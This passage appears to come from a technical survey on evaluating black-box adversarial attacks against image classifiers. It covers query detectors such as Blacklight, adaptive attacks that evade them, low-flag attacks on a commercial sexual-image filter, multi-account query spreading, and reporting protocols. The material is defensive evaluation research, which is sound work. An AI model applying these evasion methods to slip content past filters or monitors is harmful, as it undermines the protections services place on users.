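| Square Attack | 0 | 93 | 29 | 99 |
| HopSkipJump | 0 | 82 | 0 | 76 |
| QEBA | 0 | 98 | 0 | 95 |
| SurFree | 0 | 81 | 0 | 67 |
| Boundary Attack | 0 | 98 | 0 | 90 |

The adapted attacks were also cheap. NES needed about 1,540 queries against Blacklight, compared with about 900 against an undefended network. At the prices online services charge, the extra queries cost less than a dollar.

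Stricter settings did not stop the adapted attacks. Feng and colleagues lowered the similarity Blacklight requires to flag an image, which raised its false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small photographs. Every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Against Blacklight and PIHA together, the attacks succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time.

Unmodified attacks defeated the 2019 detector. Square Attack needed an average of two accounts, SurFree three and HopSkipJump 21. The detector still allowed about 50 queries per account, but Square Attack needed only 67 in total. Square Attack also had an easier task than the attacks in the 2019 tests, because it had access to scores and could succeed with any wrong label.

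### Replies and newer detectors

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates of a broad class of detectors that store past queries. The limits formalise the trade-off between detecting attacks and raising false alarms, which designers had been settling by trial and error.

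In response, two papers changed how detectors compare queries. *AdvQDet* (2024) trains CLIP, a large image encoder, to give similar encodings to altered copies of an image, even when an attacker tries to prevent it. Its average detection rate over five datasets and seven attacks was 97% with three queries and 99% with five. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the most similar earlier query and looks for attack patterns in the resulting graph. Both papers report good results against adaptive attacks.

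*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) addresses a different weakness: some honest users send near-identical images, as a security camera does all day. Its detector first groups similar queries, using a looser and more random form of Blacklight's matching. Once a group has 15 queries, the detector tests whether the scores for the first query's label are correlated over time. They should be correlated in an attack, because each query depends on earlier answers.

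The table shows how many of 100 CIFAR-10 test sequences each detector flagged. Each sequence had 50 queries.

| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, retuned | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attack | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One image with random noise | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Blacklight's false-alarm rate depends on who uses the service. It flagged none of the sequences of unrelated photographs but all of the camera sequences. Retuning it to stop flagging the camera sequences made it miss almost half of the attacks.

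The evidence that the new detector resists adaptive attackers is weaker. Lee and colleagues ran adapted versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack on 20 CIFAR-10 images, and neither ever succeeded against the detector's first stage. But both also failed against Blacklight, where Feng and colleagues had reached success rates of 82% and 98% with the same two methods. The attacks in the newer test were evidently much weaker, so their failure is little evidence that the new detector is robust. The test also did not include an attacker who tries to disguise the pattern in the scores.

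Attacks are still improving. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) presents a label-only attack that Blacklight never detected under its ImageNet settings.

### What to report besides robust accuracy

Robust accuracy can describe a classifier with a detector, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary queries the service refuses or how much effort the attack takes. The network that Feng and colleagues protected with Blacklight had 91.73% clean accuracy. If the attacked images were ones it classified correctly, its robust accuracy was about 92% under standard Square Attack and about 6% under the adapted version.

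An evaluation should therefore also report the share of attacks detected before they succeed, the number of queries before the first alarm, the false-alarm rate on realistic traffic, and the number of accounts or flagged queries a successful attack uses up. The detection rate alone can be misleading, because the 2019 detector raised an alarm during every attack, yet most attacks still succeeded when accounts were free.

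Papers also use "false positive rate" to mean two things. Feng and colleagues mean the share of ordinary queries that the detector flags. In one of their comparisons, Lee and colleagues mean the share of flagged queries that were ordinary, which averaged 31% for Blacklight on CIFAR-10. Suppose a service receives a million queries, 1,000 of them from attacks, and its detector flags all 1,000 plus 0.2% of the rest. About 2,000 of the 3,000 flagged queries are then ordinary, so the false positive rate is 0.2% by the first definition and 67% by the second.

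Spreading queries over many accounts helps an attacker avoid detection only if the detector treats the accounts separately. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studied a related problem, in which attackers copy a chat model by training another model on its answers. Monitoring all accounts together caught campaigns spread over many accounts in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms, while monitoring each account separately caught almost none. Even pooled monitoring could not detect campaigns whose queries had the same distribution as ordinary traffic.

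### When some queries cost more than others

Many services punish certain queries even without a stateful detector. A social network that filters banned pictures may suspend a user after several violations. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore measure the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where Q_total counts all queries, Q_flagged counts those that the classifier puts in a forbidden class, c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. "Flagged" here refers to the classifier's own label, not to an alarm about similar queries.

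Existing label-only attacks do badly by this measure. On ImageNet, with the original class treated as forbidden, RayS needed 328 queries to reach a median perturbation of 8/255, and 244 of them were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues designed variants that approach the boundary from the permitted side in small steps, so that they cross it less often. They tested one on a commercial filter for sexual images, with a median perturbation of 32/255:

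| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts, at seven flagged queries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Stealthy RayS | 311 | 79 | 12 |

By the formula, the stealthy version costs less once c_flagged exceeds about 0.92 · c₀. Stealth is much harder to justify for attacks with an ℓ2 budget, where the stealthiest variants needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that those variants are worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about a thousand times as much as an ordinary one. They recommend that papers report both query counts so that readers can apply their own cost estimates.

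Later work questions how much these reductions in flagged queries help in practice. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that stealthy attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and designs attacks to minimise a combined measure of both. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries would be enough to alert a defender.

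Attacks that make fewer flagged queries may also be easier for a stateful detector to catch. Approaching the boundary in small steps produces a long run of near-identical images, the pattern Blacklight is designed to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test against such detectors, so their query counts don't show how many queries the attacks would need against a service that uses both kinds of monitoring.

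## How can results from different papers and defence families be compared fairly?

Two careful studies can get very different results for the same kind of network. Under transfer attacks, an undefended CIFAR-10 network kept at least 70% accuracy in tests by Dong and colleagues but had 0.0% accuracy in tests by Sitawarin and colleagues. Defences from the two papers can't be compared fairly until the cause of this gap is known.

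The perturbation budget probably doesn't explain the difference. Dong and colleagues used 8/255. Sitawarin and colleagues give no figure for CIFAR-10, but their adversarially trained network kept 68.8% accuracy under its worst transfer attack, close to the 70.53% that Fenaux and colleagues measured for defended networks at 8/255. A much larger budget would have left far less accuracy. The undefended networks also differ, with clean accuracies of 92.6% and 96.3%, but this can't explain much either. Twelve ordinary networks averaged 1.57% accuracy under Fenaux and colleagues' strongest attack, so none of them can have kept more than about 19%.

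The remaining differences are the surrogates and how each paper picked its result. Dong and colleagues built all four of their attacks on the adversarially trained TRADES network, a poor match for an ordinary target. Sitawarin and colleagues used both ordinary and defended surrogates, and reported accuracy under the most damaging of their 264 attacks. They published only that figure for the undefended network, so the effects of the two differences can't be separated exactly.

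The averages from Fenaux and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much the surrogate and the choice of attack each affect the measured accuracy. Their attacks left undefended targets with 72% to 79% accuracy on average when the surrogate was defended, and with about 23% when it was not. Picking the strongest attack lowered the 23% to under 2%. By this estimate, the surrogate accounts for about 50 points of the roughly 70-point difference, and picking the strongest attack accounts for about 20.

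With the TRADES surrogate, the four attacks left accuracy between 70.3% and 73.3%, so using the strongest instead of the weakest lowered it by only 3 points. Searching for the strongest attack helps mainly once the surrogate suits the target.

Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the mismatch. They mapped how much six ImageNet networks rely on each spatial frequency, from coarse patterns to fine detail. The three ordinary networks relied on most frequencies about equally but hardly used a few, such as the very lowest. The three adversarially trained networks relied mainly on those few. A perturbation follows its surrogate's gradient, so it would mostly change patterns that a network of the other kind hardly uses. Transfer between the two kinds was generally very low, although attacks from all six surrogates transferred well to an ordinary ResNet-50.

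The poor match may also have affected another conclusion. Dong and colleagues found that newer transfer attacks did no better than a plain iterative attack on CIFAR-10, and suggested that attacks overfit less to the surrogate when images are small. They would have seen the same result if no attack transferred well from their surrogate.

### Settings that move the score

Tests of query attacks differ in more ways. The table lists the settings of seven CIFAR-10 tests, with perturbation budgets on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

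| Test | Budget | Query limit | Published score | Query attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 8 | 20,000 | Accuracy on all 10,000 test images | Standard |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7.65 | 10,000 | Success rate on images classified correctly at first | Standard |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues (AAA) | 8 | 2,500 | Accuracy | Standard |
| Sitawarin and colleagues | Not stated | 100 and 1,000 | Accuracy | Standard |
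| Javeri and colleagues | 12.75 | 1,000 | Success rate, 1,000 images | Standard |
| Dashtbani and colleagues | 12.75 | 10,000 | Success rate, 1,000 images | Standard and adapted |
| Feng and colleagues | 12.75 | 100,000 | Success rate, 100 images | Standard and adapted |

A larger budget lowers accuracy, and the drop is steep for adversarially trained networks. Under the score-based attack NATTACK, the TRADES network kept 55.8% accuracy at 8 steps and 50% at about 9.4, a loss of roughly 4 points per step. If that rate continued, moving from 8 steps to 12.75 would lower accuracy by about 19 points. An ordinary network's accuracy is already close to zero at 8 steps, so a larger budget narrows the gap between the two networks and makes adversarial training look less useful.

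More queries also lower accuracy, but not equally for every defence. Javeri and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues both ran Square Attack at 12.75/255 on a ResNet-18 with defences that alter the scores it returns. One paper allowed 1,000 queries and the other 10,000. With the higher limit, the attack's success rate was 2.4 points higher against the sine version of AAA and 12.6 points higher against random scaling. A low query limit therefore favours random scaling when these two defences are compared.

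Attack success rates count only the images that a network classified correctly before the attack, so they can make networks with different accuracy under attack look similar. The network with provable guarantees tested by Dong and colleagues had 66.3% clean accuracy and 34.3% accuracy under 20 steps of BIM. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% and 48.3%. The two networks are 14 points apart under attack when all images are counted, but 52% and 55% of the images that each first classified correctly survive the attack. A stricter filter, which keeps only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly, also removes difficult images and so tends to raise every model's accuracy under attack.

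Adapting the attack to the defence lowers accuracy most when the defence works by disrupting the attack's search for adversarial examples. For example, the detector Blacklight stopped the standard Square Attack every time but stopped an adapted version only 7% of the time. Adversarial training makes the network itself harder to fool, so an attacker gains less by adapting. Comparisons that use only standard attacks are therefore biased against adversarial training.

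Some papers report perturbation size instead of accuracy at a fixed budget. Sitawarin and colleagues did this for label-only attacks with 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump needed an average change of about 7 steps on the undefended network, 12 on PubDef and 39 on the adversarially trained network. These averages can't be converted to robust accuracy, because a few images that need very large changes can raise the mean.

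Robustness rankings also depend on the attack. On ImageNet, the undefended network ranked as the most robust of the three under HopSkipJump, which needed an average change of 51 steps. It ranked last under GeoDA, another label-only attack, which needed only 30. With 1,000 queries on a large photograph, HopSkipJump had probably not moved far from its starting image. The smaller number is the better guide, since an attacker can use either method.

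Arithmetic can correct only for differences in which images the papers count, and only if the tested sample is representative. Comparing results obtained with different perturbation budgets, query limits or attackers requires a new test.

### Comparing attackers with equal knowledge

Papers that introduce attacks have the same problem. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of pitfalls in black-box evaluation, classified 164 attacks published from 2014 to 2023 by what each attacker needs. The table lists the survey's four dimensions and shows where two attackers from earlier sections fall on each.

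| What the attacker has | Possible levels | Square Attack alone | PubDef's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries before the final attempt | None, or as many as the service allows | Yes | None |
| Answers to those queries | Label only, scores for the top few labels, or all scores | All scores | – |
| Overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data | None, partial or complete | No data | Complete, through public models |
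| Amount of data | Too little to train a useful model, or enough | None | None |

An attacker who downloads a model counts as having the data used to train it, even without holding any of the images. The type of answer the target returns matters only if the attacker makes queries, so the scheme has 24 combinations. No attack had been published for half of them. Only one attack was designed for services that return scores for the top few labels, although many commercial services do this. Hardly anyone had studied attackers with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which is a common situation outside research.

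CIFAR-10 sits at the other extreme, because its public training images give an attacker complete overlap and as much data as the defender.

Suya and colleagues then reran a published ImageNet comparison, this time giving both attacks the same knowledge. ODS-RGF, an attack from 2020, uses four surrogate models to choose the directions in which it queries the target. The original comparison was with Square Attack, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four in the simplest possible way, by first running a transfer attack built on the surrogates and then running Square Attack only on the images where the transfer attack failed.

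| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, four surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack, same four surrogates | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed fewer queries than plain Square Attack, as its paper reported. But the saving came from having surrogates, and the simple combination used them more than ten times as efficiently. The combination's very low average query count also suggests that the transferred version of most images succeeded immediately.

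More information does not guarantee a stronger attack, either. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a service that returns only the top label and its score. In tests with up to 100,000 queries per image and a wrong label chosen in advance as the target, the adapted attack clearly beat the one existing attack for this setting. But Sign Flip Attack, which uses only the label, did better at most query counts. A label-only attack is therefore a necessary baseline even when scores are available.

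Comparing transfer attacks after the same number of steps can be misleading, because an attacker cares about time and steps can take very different amounts of it. After 100 steps, an attack that combines momentum with input diversity (MIDI-FGSM) was slightly behind SMI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient over regions of the image. But each MIDI-FGSM step took about half as long, and the attack came out ahead when both had 30 minutes for every five images. The usual 40 steps had badly understated its strength, as its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough.

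Running a transfer attack for more steps doesn't always make it more successful. Against an adversarially trained network, success peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates kept rising. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect in untargeted attacks on ImageNet. Momentum methods did best with ten steps and got worse with more, while most other methods levelled off at around 50. The attacker can't tell from the surrogates when to stop, because success on them reaches 100% almost immediately. A tester with access to the target can record its accuracy at several step counts and report the lowest.

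Easy tests can also hide differences between attacks. With a budget of 16/255, almost every untargeted transfer attack succeeded on ordinary networks. At 8/255, the success rates in one such test fell below 60%, and against an adversarially trained network the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart.

The survey's new experiments are small, with 100 images in the transfer tests, and all use ImageNet. They are good evidence that rankings can change when attackers get equal resources, but they don't give a ranking for CIFAR-10.

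### Nine models under one attack

Results are easiest to compare when one team runs the same attack on every model. Sitawarin and colleagues ran Square Attack on three CIFAR-10 networks: an undefended one, an adversarially trained one, and PubDef, which was trained on attacks transferred from four public models. They tested each network without noise and with two levels of random noise added to every input image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

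| Network | Noise | Clean | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | Dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 96.3 | 36.6 | 0.2 | No |
| Undefended | 0.01 | 92.0 | 71.0 | 53.2 | Yes |
| Undefended | 0.02 | 89.2 | 75.4 | 66.2 | Yes |
| Adversarially trained | None | 85.3 | 77.9 | 67.3 | Yes |
| Adversarially trained | 0.01 | 85.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 | Yes |
| Adversarially trained | 0.02 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 78.9 | Yes |
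| PubDef | None | 96.1 | 55.2 | 8.8 | No |
| PubDef | 0.01 | 92.6 | 81.4 | 75.6 | No |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 79.8 | No |

One model dominates another if it is at least as accurate both with and without an attack, and more accurate in at least one of the two cases. These figures then give no reason to choose the dominated model, whatever the share of attacked images. The same five models are dominated at 100 and at 1,000 queries. PubDef with noise of 0.01 dominates the adversarially trained network without noise and both noisy versions of the undefended network. PubDef with noise of 0.02 dominates all three versions of the adversarially trained network.

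With noise of 0.02, PubDef leads the adversarially trained network by only 0.9 points at 1,000 queries and 0.4 points at 100, which could easily be chance. Its 3.9-point lead in clean accuracy is much less likely to be. Only a 0.2-point lead over PubDef in clean accuracy keeps the undefended network without noise from being dominated.

The result also holds only for this attack. White-box PGD reduces PubDef's accuracy to zero, so the adversarially trained network would again be a reasonable choice if the table had a column for attackers who have the model's weights.

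### How many inputs must be attacked?

Without the three PubDef rows, no model in the table dominates another, because every gain under attack comes with some loss of clean accuracy. Someone choosing between the remaining models has to decide how much each kind of accuracy is worth. One way is to ask what share of the images, q, comes from attackers. Average accuracy is then

(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · accuracy under attack

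Take the adversarially trained network without noise (85.3% clean, 67.3% after 1,000 queries) and the undefended network with noise of 0.02 (89.2% and 66.2%). The undefended network is 3.9 points ahead on clean images and 1.1 points behind on attacked ones. The two averages are equal when

q = 3.9 / (3.9 + 1.1) = 0.78

Adversarial training gives the higher average accuracy only if more than 78% of the images are attacked, but this comparison adds noise only to the undefended network. Adding noise of 0.02 to the adversarially trained network lowers its clean accuracy by only 0.3 points and raises its accuracy under 1,000 queries by 11.6 points. The table shows the break-even share against the undefended network with noise of 0.02.

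| Adversarially trained network | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 61% | 78% |
| With noise of 0.02 | 40% | 25% |

The 78% is also statistically uncertain because it depends on a gap of 1.1 points. If each accuracy under attack came from a separate sample of 1,000 images, the margin of error on that gap would be about 4 points either way. The break-even share could then be as low as 43%, or adversarial training might not break even at any share.

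An attacker who adapted to the noise would probably change the result more than sampling error would. These tests used standard Square Attack, which doesn't average the answers to repeated queries to cancel the noise. Nearly all of the undefended network's 66.2% accuracy under attack comes from the noise, because without noise its accuracy is only 0.2%. If averaging reduced the 66.2% to 20%, adversarial training without noise would be ahead once 8% of the images were attacked.

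### Why the average misleads about a determined attacker

The calculation treats attacks as a fixed share of ordinary traffic, but an attacker decides how many images to send and which ones. If the outcomes for each image are independent, an attacker who needs at least one of five images to be misclassified has about an 86% chance of success against a network with 67.3% accuracy under attack and 87% against one with 66.2%. The two networks are practically the same for that attacker, whatever q is.

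The average also gives every error the same weight. A mislabelled holiday photograph may cost a service almost nothing, while a banned image that passes its filter could cost a great deal. If an error on an attacked image is c times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even point satisfies

q / (1 − q) = 3.9 / (1.1 · c)

With c = 100, adversarial training without noise becomes the better choice once about 3.4% of the images are attacked, even with the unadapted results.

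Averaging over different attacks is misleading for a similar reason. If three attacks leave a model with 90%, 90% and 0% accuracy, the average is 60%, but an attacker who can try all three will use the third. Dong and colleagues list such averaging among the flaws of DeepSec, an earlier platform for testing defences. Another flaw was that it tested defences with adversarial examples built on undefended models.

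### A short protocol for reporting results

The following would make most CIFAR-10 results comparable without a new experiment:

1. Name the network, its training data and its clean accuracy on all 10,000 test images. Report an undefended network of the same design under the same attacks.
2. Give accuracy at 8/255 and plot it for a range of budgets, so that readers can compare it with tests at 12.75/255.
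3. Count all test images, or a random sample whose size is stated. For defences that can refuse an image, list right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.
4. For transfer attacks, include ordinary surrogates and at least one with the same type of defence as the target. State whether the attacker may train or fine-tune a model.
5. For query attacks, give accuracy after 1, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. The first figure matters because a random pattern can succeed by itself: Square Attack's first query, before it had learned anything, fooled about 35% of images in one ImageNet test by Suya and colleagues. Include a label-only attack and one that starts from a transferred image.
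6. Run every attack in its standard form and in a form adapted to the defence, and let it continue until its success stops rising. Report computing time as well as queries.
7. If one defence gets an extra such as input noise, give it to the others too.
8. Report the accuracy that remains when each image faces every attack in turn, and publish the result for each image and attack. Readers can then work out the worst case for whichever attacker they have in mind.
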